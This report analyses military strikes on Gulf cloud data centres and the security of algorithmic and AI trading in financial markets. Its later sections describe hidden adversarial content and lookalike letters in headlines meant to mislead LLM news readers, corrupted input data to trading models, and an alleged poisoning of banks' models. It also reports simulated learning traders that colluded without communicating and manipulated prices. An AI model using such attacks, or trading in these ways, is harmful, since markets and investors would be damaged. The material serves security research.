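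*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site, but Amazon described an impact nearby, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. Iran may have aimed at the site and missed, or it may have hit the site by accident and later claimed that it was deliberate.

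In July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence of the strike, and neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed it. The service had already been offline for months, so the outage does not show whether the site was destroyed. The lack of official confirmation is also weak evidence against the strike, since the investigative group Bellingcat found signs that the UAE authorities had repeatedly played down damage from Iranian drones, according to DW.

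### Why the backup sites failed together

AWS divides its cloud into regions, such as the UAE and Bahrain. Each region contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. The zones are in separate places, typically within about 100 kilometres of each other, and fast cables connect them. If one building burns down, a customer with a copy in another zone can keep running. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that a 2021 fire at a Strasbourg data centre of the French company OVHcloud took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

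The zones are close together so that databases can copy data between them quickly. A bank must not lose a payment it has already confirmed, so its database may wait for a second zone to store each change before going on to the next. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a zone 100 kilometres away takes about 1 millisecond. From Dubai to Frankfurt, roughly 5,000 kilometres, it takes at least 50 milliseconds. If updates to an account must happen one after another, the account could take 1,000 a second with the nearby copy but only 20 with the distant one. Many customers therefore keep a current copy nearby and either an older backup far away or no distant copy at all.

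This design works well against independent accidents. Suppose a region has three sites, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by accident in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a billion. The real chance is higher, because a heatwave or a faulty software update could affect all three.

Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that an enemy attacks the region that year, and that an attack would disable each site with a probability of 70%. The chance of losing all three to an attack is then about 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0034, or 1 in 290. These figures are invented, but even if an attack were ten times less likely, the chance would still be far greater than 1 in a billion.

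Most of the increase arises because the failures are no longer independent. The possibility of an attack raises each site's chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000. An engineer who used the higher figure but still treated the failures as independent would put the chance of losing all three sites at about 1 in 2 million. The true figure is almost 7,000 times higher, because one enemy decision endangers every site. A fourth site nearby would make losing all the sites by accident a thousand times less likely, but losing them all to an attack only 30% less likely.

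In the UAE, the March strikes disabled two of the three zones. AWS said that the third was working normally, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The zones were in separate buildings but were clearly not fully independent. In September AWS was still trying to recover resources in the third zone, though later damage might explain this.

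Customers that could move their systems to another region fared much better. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, did so overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. AWS advised others to restore their backups in a different region, ideally in Europe, according to 404 Media. After the first Bahrain zone went down in March, AWS urged customers there to move elsewhere. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most did so before the second zone went down in April.

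The weeks between the two failures probably saved a great deal of data. If Iran had disabled both Bahrain zones on the same day, customers without a copy abroad would have had no time to make one. The government of Bahrain had moved about 85% of its data to AWS from 2019 onwards, though it is not clear how much was still there in April.

### Whether the strikes interrupted any military AI

The damaged sites provided general cloud services, and nobody has shown that military AI ran on them. It could have, because the American military used Anthropic's Claude models during the same war and Claude runs on AWS. But AWS has data centres all over the world, so the military's use of Claude may have run elsewhere. Kahn reports that it is not known whether the attacks affected any American military computing.

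DefenseScoop asked AWS whether the three sites hosted American government or military work. A spokesperson did not answer and pointed to the company's public updates. The Pentagon did not immediately comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government operations in the United States. He thought the Gulf sites might have held contractors' data and other material that military operations did not depend on.

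American storage rules support Gorman's account. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* quotes researchers at the legal journal Just Security, who explain that cloud companies must keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases. Moving it to Amazon's Gulf sites would take special authorisation, and the researchers knew of none. A secret authorisation is possible, but on the public evidence, the strikes probably had little or no effect on American military AI.

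Amazon's losses are still relevant to armed forces, because a military AI model needs the same kind of building, with the same power and cooling. To close the sites, Iran needed their locations and drones with enough range to reach them, but no knowledge of machine learning or access to a network.

### Large AI sites, power and cables

The Gulf states are building data centres for AI on a much larger scale. The Middle East Institute estimates that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8 to 10 gigawatts in total. The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42, an Emirati AI company. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, will use 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and costs about $30 billion. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In April, Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE but has not done so.

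A campus like this is an attractive target because so much expensive computing is in one place. An attacker could disable it without hitting the chips. Clancy and Naugle explain that the newest AI equipment produces so much heat that it needs liquid cooling, and much of a data centre's cooling plant stands outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. Generators and gas turbines are exposed too, and the fences and guards that can stop a saboteur on foot offer no protection against drones.

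However, an AI site may hold less data that cannot be replaced. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Its owner can keep copies on several continents, and developers who save a training run regularly can resume it elsewhere. A bank that kept its only records in Bahrain could not restore them from a copy. The model's owner would struggle to find enough spare chips to run it, because few places could supply a gigawatt of specialised computing at short notice.

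Attackers can also shut down a data centre by cutting off its energy or water supply. Egypt Independent points out that threats to oil facilities and desalination plants also endanger data centres, which use a lot of both. Diesel generators can cover a short power cut, but in a long one they would need steady fuel deliveries in the middle of a war.

Cables may matter more to armed forces than the data centres in the Gulf do. If the United States keeps its sensitive computing at home, its staff in the Middle East need a connection to reach it. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Gorman says that accidental cuts in the Middle East have isolated entire regions, and that the number of separate international routes has not kept pace with the growth in data centres. Armed forces also have satellites, but these carry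 much less data. Cable cuts would also make it harder for customers to move their data abroad, which worked for Careem, because they need the same cables to do so.

Relying on distant data centres can also widen a war. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Fortune that as armies fight with more drones and robots, their enemies will have reason to strike the data centres that control these machines, even in other countries. The Gulf strikes are only a partial example, because Iran was already attacking the UAE and Bahrain for hosting American bases.

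### When a commercial data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers may target only military objectives. Article 52(2) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for an object to qualify. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. According to Just Security, this definition is widely accepted as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the protocol.

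ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that there is a serious case for treating a commercial data centre as a military objective if it materially supports intelligence processing, operational planning or AI-enabled targeting. The attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. According to a Just Security primer from July 2026, continued civilian use of a building does not by itself make a strike on it unlawful, but a remote connection with military action is not enough to justify one.

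Lawyers disagree about whether some military uses make a data centre a lawful target. Running an army's targeting software plainly contributes to military action, but running its payroll is much further removed from the fighting. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that under the dominant view, an entire building can qualify as a target once it makes an effective contribution to military action. A few racks of military servers could therefore make a target of a building that hundreds of civilian customers use, although the attacker would still have to consider the harm to them.

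*Clouds of war*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses whether data can itself be a military objective. If it can, an army could justify destroying part of a building to destroy the data inside. The paper also discusses the legal protection of staff. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is unclear whether a technician does so by keeping a targeting system running.

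The digital rights group SMEX takes the firmest position, arguing that data centres should not count as lawful targets at all. But SMEX also urges governments and operators to take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets, and so concedes that military use can change their status. Its advice is sound even if its general rule goes too far. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that an army that puts military systems on a shared civilian cloud may also face legal questions, because doing so makes a strike on civilians' services more likely.

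On the public evidence, Iran's legal case for the March strikes looks weak. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains that a commercial site doing purely civilian work is protected, and nobody has shown that these sites did anything else. Fars said that the purpose of the Bahrain attack was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to establish that role before striking, so this explanation weakens Iran's case if Fars reported it correctly.

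Iran's opponents have used a similar argument. About a week after the Amazon strikes, an American-Israeli missile hit the digital security centre of Sepah Bank in Tehran because of the bank's alleged ties to the Iranian military, according to the Asia Society. If both sides treat weak military ties as grounds for attack, data centres will have little protection in practice, whatever their legal status.

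### Losing a model by decision

A government can also lose its computing, or the models it uses, if somebody withdraws them. Clancy and Naugle compare this with air power. If a country borrows another's aircraft carriers or airfields, the owner may deny it access, and a country that can't build its own aircraft always depends on a foreign supplier.

An army that uses the same model in data centres on three continents could keep using it after missiles destroyed any one of them, but the company that owns the model could withdraw access at all three on the same afternoon. If the supplier runs the model, access stops at once. If the army has a copy on its own machines, the copy may keep working, but it will receive no improvements or security fixes, and using it may break the contract.

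The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer's own government can cause the loss of an AI product. Anthropic's power lay in its terms of use. The government decided to give up Claude, and Anthropic did not switch it off in wartime.

The ban came too close to the attack on Iran to show how long replacing the model would take. Changing the contract is easy, but engineers then have to connect the new model to classified data, rewrite the instructions they had adjusted to the old one, and repeat the tests. Analysts have to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make. They and the engineers can do much of this work before a dispute begins if the surrounding software, such as the Maven Smart System, can accept models from several companies.

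Control over chips gives governments similar power over each other. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in July the Trump administration announced rules letting G42 and American companies in the UAE obtain advanced AI chips without export licences. A later administration could reverse those rules. Csernatoni and Pawlak advise the European Union to rely less on American models because of the same worry. But a break with the Gulf would also hurt the United States. Winter-Levy has long argued that building AI data centres there makes the United States too dependent on other countries for something vital to its economy and security.

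### What each remedy protects against

Keeping copies abroad is the cheapest remedy, and the only one that the Gulf strikes really tested. It worked for customers who could move in time. A distant copy costs money to store, may be minutes or hours out of date when the original is lost, and may come under the power of a foreign court or government. These are minor drawbacks compared with permanently losing a ministry's records. Owners of services that must restart within hours also need reserved computing capacity abroad, because thousands of displaced customers may be looking for it at once.

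The UAE is considering a network of data centres across the country in place of the single 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi, though the plan is not final and is not expected to change Stargate UAE. Dispersal would make the computing capacity harder to destroy. If 25 sites of 200 megawatts replaced the 5-gigawatt campus, Iran would have to hit all 25 to do the same damage. But each site would need its own power, cooling and protection. Because the country is small, all the sites would also still be within range of Iran, so they would lack the independence that the 1 in a billion figure depends on.

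Physical defences range from cheap nets and jammers to interceptor missiles and underground halls. A data centre never moves, so a drone can fly to its stored coordinates without a pilot, which makes jamming the pilot's radio link useless. Jamming satellite navigation may send the drone off course, but Ukraine's long-range drones can already navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Interceptors and underground halls would work better, but Winter-Levy warns that the more an operator spends on them, the harder it becomes to make money from the site. Stocking spare parts would cost much less and would shorten repairs, especially if a war has closed the shipping routes.

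None of these measures helps if a supplier withdraws its model. A local model, which runs on the user's own computers, protects against that and against cut cables. It is usually smaller and less capable than the best commercial models, because a headquarters or a ship has room for only a few machines, but it may be good enough to sort reports or translate intercepted messages. An army could use the strongest model while it has a connection and the local one when the connection fails, provided staff practise with the local one often enough to know what it gets wrong.

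A second supplier is useful only if it fails for different reasons from the first. A bank that uses two cloud companies with data centres in Dubai is protected against a contract dispute with one of them, but not against an air raid. An army that buys the same model from two resellers is still exposed to a ban on the model's developer or a fault in the model. To be independent of the first supplier, the backup would need a different developer and a data centre far away, and the customer would have to pay for both even in years when nothing goes wrong. Most commercial customers have not done this, and since the war they have had to weigh it against higher insurance costs as well. Armed forces have a stronger reason to pay, because an enemy will try to disrupt the service when they need it most.

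## Trading algorithms: the 2010 crash, the forged news report of 2013 and traders that learn

Trading programs can do harm even when they run exactly as their owners intended, because each one responds to prices that the others are moving. Computers complete as much as 75% of trades in some markets (Frazier, 2024, *Selling Spirals*). Many of these programs, including the one at the centre of the 2010 crash, follow fixed rules and are not trained AI models. Past accidents still matter for AI because a trained model that trades automatically in the same market can set off the same reactions.

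### The crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the European debt crisis was pushing down American share prices. The main share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast, according to a joint report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

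The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. When few buy orders are waiting in the market, each sale pushes the price down further. By 2:30 on the afternoon of the crash, the waiting buy orders for E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, according to the regulators' summary reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

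At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold them all in 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale.

The rule was dangerous because trading volume can rise without any new buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. A program that sells 9% of the volume sells 900 contracts when 10,000 are traded in a minute and 3,600 when 40,000 are traded, even if traders are just passing the same contracts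 back and forth.

The E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes and then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Waiting buy orders were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. According to a filing published by the SEC, sales of 1,100 contracts worth less than $60 million lowered the price by 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in the last half second. Nearly half of that drop took 5 milliseconds and came from about 400 contracts in stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level.

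The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers placed new orders, and the price steadied and began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back. It had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators agreed. The fund's sales also support this account. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so while the price was rising, so the size of the sale cannot explain the crash without a shortage of buyers.

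Pauses helped less in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. When the systems stopped, staff had to work out whether the prices were real or the data was faulty. Some firms left the market. Others switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares. Sell orders kept arriving and were matched with placeholder bids of a penny, which nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

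When a firm pauses its own trading, the market loses a buyer but the sellers remain, whereas an exchange's pause stops both. Frazier credits human intervention with the recovery. That is plausible for individual shares, where people had to check their data before returning, but the E-Mini pause lasted five seconds, which is hardly enough time for anyone to intervene.

### Later disputes over the cause

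In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which in finance means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. They alleged that he had made $40 million this way, according to Peterson's *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (2015). The CFTC claimed in its complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, that his orders had "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but pleading guilty to deceiving other traders does not show that he caused the crash.

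Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, considered it "highly unlikely" that he did, and found that the data fitted the regulators' original account. Another explanation is that the links between exchanges broke down. The same share trades on several exchanges, and arbitrageurs keep its prices together by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen, writing for INSEAD Knowledge, report that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the first shares affected were also the first to crash. A seller on one exchange could then reach only the buyers there. Their journal article, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, calls this evidence "suggestive".

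These explanations can all be partly true, since fake orders, a clumsy program and broken links between exchanges would each make a shortage of buyers worse. The dispute matters for security because it affects how easily an attacker could cause another such crash. The evidence suggests that the crash also needed a frightened market and an enormous genuine sale, so an attacker would have to wait for similar conditions. If one man's fake orders had been enough, a government could presumably cause such a crash whenever it liked.

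### The forged report of April 2013

On 23 April 2013 someone took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the message appeared at 1:08 p.m. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes and had fully recovered by 1:18. American shares briefly lost an estimated $134 billion in value according to Dawn, or $136 billion according to *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015).

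The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed the hack. At least one other group did too, according to KQED, and nobody had confirmed either claim at the time. In 2016 American prosecutors charged two alleged members of the Syrian group with offences that included a hoax about a terrorist attack. The attackers' aim is still unclear. They may have wanted to frighten people or embarrass a famous news agency, without considering the stock market.

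The attackers needed control of one Twitter account and no knowledge of any trading program. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false message never appeared on the agency's news wire, so the attackers had not got into its main service. A program or person that waited for the news to appear on the wire would have ignored the tweet.

It is unclear how much of the fall news-reading programs caused. Irene Aldridge, a consultant to hedge funds, told Dawn that many trading systems simply counted positive and negative words. Such a system would very likely have picked up "explosions" next to "White House". Other experts thought that people had read the tweet and briefly stopped buying, and that programs had reacted to the lack of buyers without reading any news. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* left open whether automated trading had caused the fall, and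 also blamed human traders.

Gambini describes research that classed the event as computer-driven because it was so fast. Speed is weak evidence here, because a program that reads a headline can sell in a fraction of a second, but prices fell for two minutes, which gave people time to read the 12-word tweet and sell. Programs probably did much of the selling, since they already made more than half of all share trades. To find out what triggered them, an investigator would need to know who sold first and what information each seller's program used, and no such record appears to be public. The trigger matters for defence because better checks on news would have stopped programs that reacted to the tweet, but not those that reacted to falling prices.

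### The tariff headline of April 2025

Twelve years later a false headline moved the market much further, though apparently nobody had forged it. On 7 April 2025 American shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs when reports spread that his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause. Fortune (2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose by over 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain after the White House called the report false. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) puts the swing at 8% in about 30 minutes.

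The false report seems to have started as a misunderstanding. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) traces it to a Fox News interview that morning, in which the presenter asked Hassett about a 90-day pause. Fortune says it started with an anonymous account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with Bloomberg News. But the timeline in GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) shows traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheering about a minute before that account posted. Analysts discussed the claim on the television channel CNBC, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC.

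Reuters' part in spreading the 2025 story undermines the common defence of checking a second source before trading. After the 2013 hoax, the market researcher Adam Sussman told Dawn that professional investors would look for the same story from Bloomberg or Reuters before selling. In 2025 a hurried trader could have found the story on CNBC, on Reuters and under the name Bloomberg. None of these independently confirmed it, and a program that counted sources would have been misled as badly as a person.

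The two cases also suggest that investors' mood matters more than the forger's skill. The White House report was far more dramatic than a rumour about trade policy, but it came on a day when shares were rising and moved them by 1%. The tariff rumour offered relief that investors badly wanted. A forger who understood this would choose a story that investors already hoped for or feared.

### How a small sale becomes a large fall

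A hypothetical market shows why the same forgery can do very different amounts of damage. The price starts at 100, and each unit sold lowers it by 0.5. A forged report persuades some owners to sell 2 units in total, so the price falls to 99.

Suppose other owners have placed stop orders to sell 2 units at 99, 2 at 98 and 2 at 97. The first sale takes the price to 98, which triggers the next, and so on until the price reaches 96. Owners have now sold 8 units, although the forged report persuaded the owners of only 2. The stop orders for the other 6 caused three quarters of the fall, and the owners who placed them may never have seen the report.

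If the highest stop order is instead at 98.5, the price falls to 99 and stays there. The fall is only a quarter as large, although the forger did the same work and the same number of people believed the report. An outsider usually can't see where all the stop orders are, so it is hard to know in advance which of these markets an attack will hit.

A shortage of buyers removes this protection. If each unit sold lowers the price by 1, as it might on an afternoon like that of 6 May 2010, the first 2 units take the price to 98. That triggers the order at 98.5, and the cascade begins.

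Suppose next that the first version of the market has a rule that pauses trading for five minutes when the price reaches 98. The owners of the next 2 units have already told their programs to sell. During the pause, the White House denies the report. If those owners cancel their orders, the price stays at 98. If they forget to cancel, but new buyers want 2 units, the purchases offset the sales and the price still stays at 98. If the new buyers want 4 units instead, the price recovers to 99. In all of these cases, the price never falls to 97, where it would trigger the stop orders.

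The pause lets people cancel orders or place new ones, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will buy. If the report is true, or nobody can check it in five minutes, the same sellers may still be there when trading resumes, and the price may fall to 96 anyway. Traders who see the price approaching 98 may also rush to sell before the pause begins. China ran into this problem in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule.

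After the 2010 crash, American regulators chose shorter pauses for individual shares, testing a five-minute halt for any share whose price had moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC also considered limits that would block trades outside a set price range, such as the sales at a penny during the crash, while letting other trades continue.

### Traders that learn

The trading programs of 2010 followed instructions, but a newer type works out its own strategy by trying different actions and repeating the profitable ones, a method called reinforcement learning. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put such programs into simulated markets, and Goldstein describes the results in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's forum.

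The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table that lists the profit it expects from every action in every situation. After each trade it revises the relevant entry. In a simplified form:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × latest result

The number *a* sets how much weight the program gives to new experience. If the old estimate was 10, the program earned 4 and *a* is 0.1, the new estimate is 9.4. In the full method, the latest result also includes the profit expected from the situation that follows, so the program can learn that an action makes money now but loses money later. At first the program often tries actions at random. As its estimates improve, it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

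In the simulated market, these programs act as speculators who receive information about an asset's true value. The other participants are noise traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, a market maker who sets prices, and long-term investors who ignore the information. Dou, Goldstein and Ji compared the programs' profits with two benchmarks, one for speculators who compete and one for speculators who act as a cartel.

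A small example shows why a cartel earns more. Two speculators know that a share priced at 100 will be worth 112. Each share they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys 3, the price rises to 106 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. If one buys 4 and the other buys 3, the first earns 4 × 5 = 20 and the second earns 15. If both buy 4, each earns only 16. Each speculator is therefore tempted to buy more, although both earn less if both do.

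The programs often ended up buying less, as a cartel would, though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. This happened when there was little noise in the market and when there was a lot, but not in between. With little noise, the others could tell from the price when one program had traded too aggressively, and they responded by trading aggressively themselves. In the example, a speculator that trades aggressively earns 20 once and then 16 in each of the two rounds of punishment, for a total of 52, compared with 54 for three rounds of restraint.

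When there was a lot of noise, the programs could not detect such behaviour, but they reached a similar result by mistake. If a program traded aggressively and had bad luck, it lowered its estimate of the value of aggressive trading. It then stopped trading that way, so the estimate stayed too low. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity".

In a second set of experiments, the programs could also plan ahead, and they learned to manipulate prices. When an asset's true value rose, they bought until its price went above that value. This attracted simulated traders that buy whatever is going up, and the programs sold to them at a profit as the price returned to the true value. The programs coordinated this without communicating.

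Regulators usually look for messages between traders or other evidence of intent before they accuse anyone of collusion. Goldstein argues that they may have to change this approach, because learning programs can produce the same result without communicating or intending to collude. This would also make a hostile government's scheme harder to recognise, since investigators would have to decide whether a suspicious pattern was sabotage or something several firms' programs had learned by themselves.

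Lower liquidity is probably the more useful effect for an attacker who spreads forged reports. Programs that trade less aggressively leave the market with fewer orders, so each sale moves the price further, as in the version of the cascade where selling one unit lowers the price by 1. Firms' software could weaken a market in this way for years before an enemy attacked it.

Nobody knows how much of this happens in practice. Goldstein concedes that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms. He also argues that the results should carry over to live markets, because a program can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. That is a good answer to the worry that people behave differently in a laboratory, but the simulated market is much simpler than a real one. Real traders who kept losing money by chasing prices might stop, and rival firms would change their programs as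 soon as they saw a chance to profit. The experiments show only that collusion without communication is possible.

### Language models that read the news

Firms can also use language models to judge whether a headline is good or bad for a company. A modern model is less likely than a word counter to confuse "no explosion" with "explosion", but it can read text that a person cannot see. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) examines headlines with malicious content hidden from human readers. A forger might, for example, replace a letter in a company's name with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet, so that the model fails to recognise the company.

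Corrupted prices are a similar danger. The same group's earlier work, outlined by the University of Liechtenstein (2026), uses an experimental deep-learning trading system that increased its starting money by 25%. The researchers consider an attacker who can alter the system's input data only slightly and briefly, which is more realistic than permanent access because trading firms guard their systems closely. Both projects study the security of individual trading systems, and neither shows that a misled model could move a whole market. That would depend on how much money followed the model and how other traders reacted.

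Language models might also herd, meaning that they copy other traders and ignore their own information. In 2025 two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated a classic laboratory test in which each trader has a private hint about an asset's value and can see earlier trades. The models relied on their own hints more than people do, though they herded more when told to maximise profit. This is mildly reassuring about copying, but a thousand funds that use the same model could still sell together if they all read the same forged headline.

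Live markets provide a little evidence. Frazier quotes a finding about the minutes of the Federal Reserve's meetings, which investors read for clues about interest rates. Since 2017, the direction of American share prices 15 seconds after the release has more often matched their direction 15 minutes after it. Frazier treats this mainly as a sign of how fast programs can steer the market. It could equally mean that the programs now interpret the minutes more accurately. Few traders can have used large language models as early as 2017, so other improvements in software probably explain part of the change.

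### What a hostile state could achieve

The best-known claim that such attacks have already begun comes from the Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, published in June 2026. According to the article, several Western financial institutions noticed unusual automated trading in March 2025, which suggested that an adversary had "poisoned" their models by subtly altering data and market signals. The article doesn't name the institutions or cite a source, and it describes the details as confidential. No bank or regulator appears to have confirmed the story.

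Unusual trading also has many innocent causes, and fears about tariffs were already unsettling markets that month. Even if somebody sent false signals, that would be data poisoning only if the firms then trained their models on them. Without better evidence, the episode should not count as a known attack, although the article presents it as a demonstration of financial warfare.

A state that wants to cause more than a few minutes of disorder could repeat its forgeries. The second might work better than the first if investors were already nervous, but traders would learn from each exposed forgery to wait for confirmation. Repetition could still do harm by making people doubt real announcements. During a war, a government would struggle to calm investors who had seen five forged statements that week. Denials quickly ended both the 2013 and the 2025 episodes, so a serious attacker would also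 try to silence or discredit whoever could deny the report.

Corrupting the price data that many firms receive would be harder, because the attacker would have to break into an exchange or a data company, but the false data might not have to fool anyone for long. On 6 May 2010, many firms withdrew from trading while they checked for problems, and faulty data was among the first they had to rule out. An attacker who made firms distrust genuine prices could cause the same withdrawal. An expert quoted by the London School of Economics recommends licensing the companies that supply the data and running stress tests in which firms receive duplicated, missing or wrongly timed prices. The tests would be cheap compared with a crash, and they would show whether staff could still trade by hand.

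Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned in 2023 that after some future crisis, people would discover that many institutions had relied on one model or one data supplier. Two accidents that Frazier describes show how a smaller crisis might start. In 2016 the pound fell by 6% overnight, and analysts blamed automated trading. In 2024 the taxi company Lyft mistakenly forecast that a measure of its profitability would rise by 500 basis points (5 percentage points) instead of 50. Trading programs quickly bought the shares, which rose by 60% before people noticed the extra zero. A check on the source would not have caught the error, because the forecast came from the company itself.

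A failure at a shared cloud provider would stop trading programs from working, as the Gulf strikes did to banking apps. If the firms that normally buy shares stopped trading while the exchange stayed open, prices could collapse, as they did for individual shares in 2010. Closing the exchange would avoid this. American stock markets stayed shut for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the financial system survived. People can postpone selling shares for several days much more easily than buying food, so a long failure of the payment system would probably hurt a country more than a closed stock exchange.

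Recent official work concentrates on break-ins. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is transforming the cyber threats that banks face. The European Systemic Risk Board, or ESRB (2026), warns that the newest models have drastically increased the risks to critical financial functions because they can rival people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also describes schemes that give selected institutions early access to the models so that those institutions can find flaws before attackers do. These warnings are mainly about attacks made with AI, but such an attack could give an opponent access to a price feed or a shared model that it would otherwise lack.

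### Why the damage might stay small

Most of the market value lost in the 2013 crash returned within ten minutes. Some investors still lost money. In the invented market, a person who sold at 97 before the price returned to 100 is 3 poorer, but the buyer is 3 richer. A short crash therefore moves money between traders more than it destroys wealth. This could make forgery attractive to a criminal who bets on the fall in advance, but it is less useful to a government that wants to weaken an enemy.

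Price falls can last longer when investors have borrowed money and their lenders demand it back. In September 2022 British pension funds had to sell government bonds as prices fell, which lowered prices further and forced more sales, until the Bank of England promised to buy bonds. That crisis began with a genuine government budget that investors disliked. A forgery could start the same process only if people believed it for days, or if the first fall did enough damage to frighten lenders even after the forgery was exposed.

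The economist Tyler Cowen, whose argument Frazier summarises, expects wider use of AI to make crashes less likely. He argues that as more firms build models, the models will differ more, because a fund that trades like everyone else can't do better for its clients. In the invented market, different models would place their stop orders at different prices, and a gap between two orders could stop the fall. The argument is persuasive for mistakes that come from one model but weaker for a false headline or a corrupted price feed, because even very different models will all start from the same false fact.

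Frazier suggests making institutions disclose which models they rely on, and the IMF wants regulators to demand similar information from investment funds and other financial companies that are not banks. Regulators could then find a dangerous shared supplier before it failed, though an attacker who stole the list could use it to choose targets. The economist Albert Kyle proposes that traders state how much they want to buy or sell and the maximum speed, and that the exchange spread the trade over the day. Under that rule, the mutual fund's sale in 2010 could not have sped up when other programs traded faster. But an investor who urgently needed to sell would have to wait, and might switch to a market without the rule.

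The Atlantic Council article proposes "canary orders", small test trades meant to provoke a revealing response from hostile programs. These orders would need careful legal limits, since Sarao's offence also involved placing orders to make other traders react.

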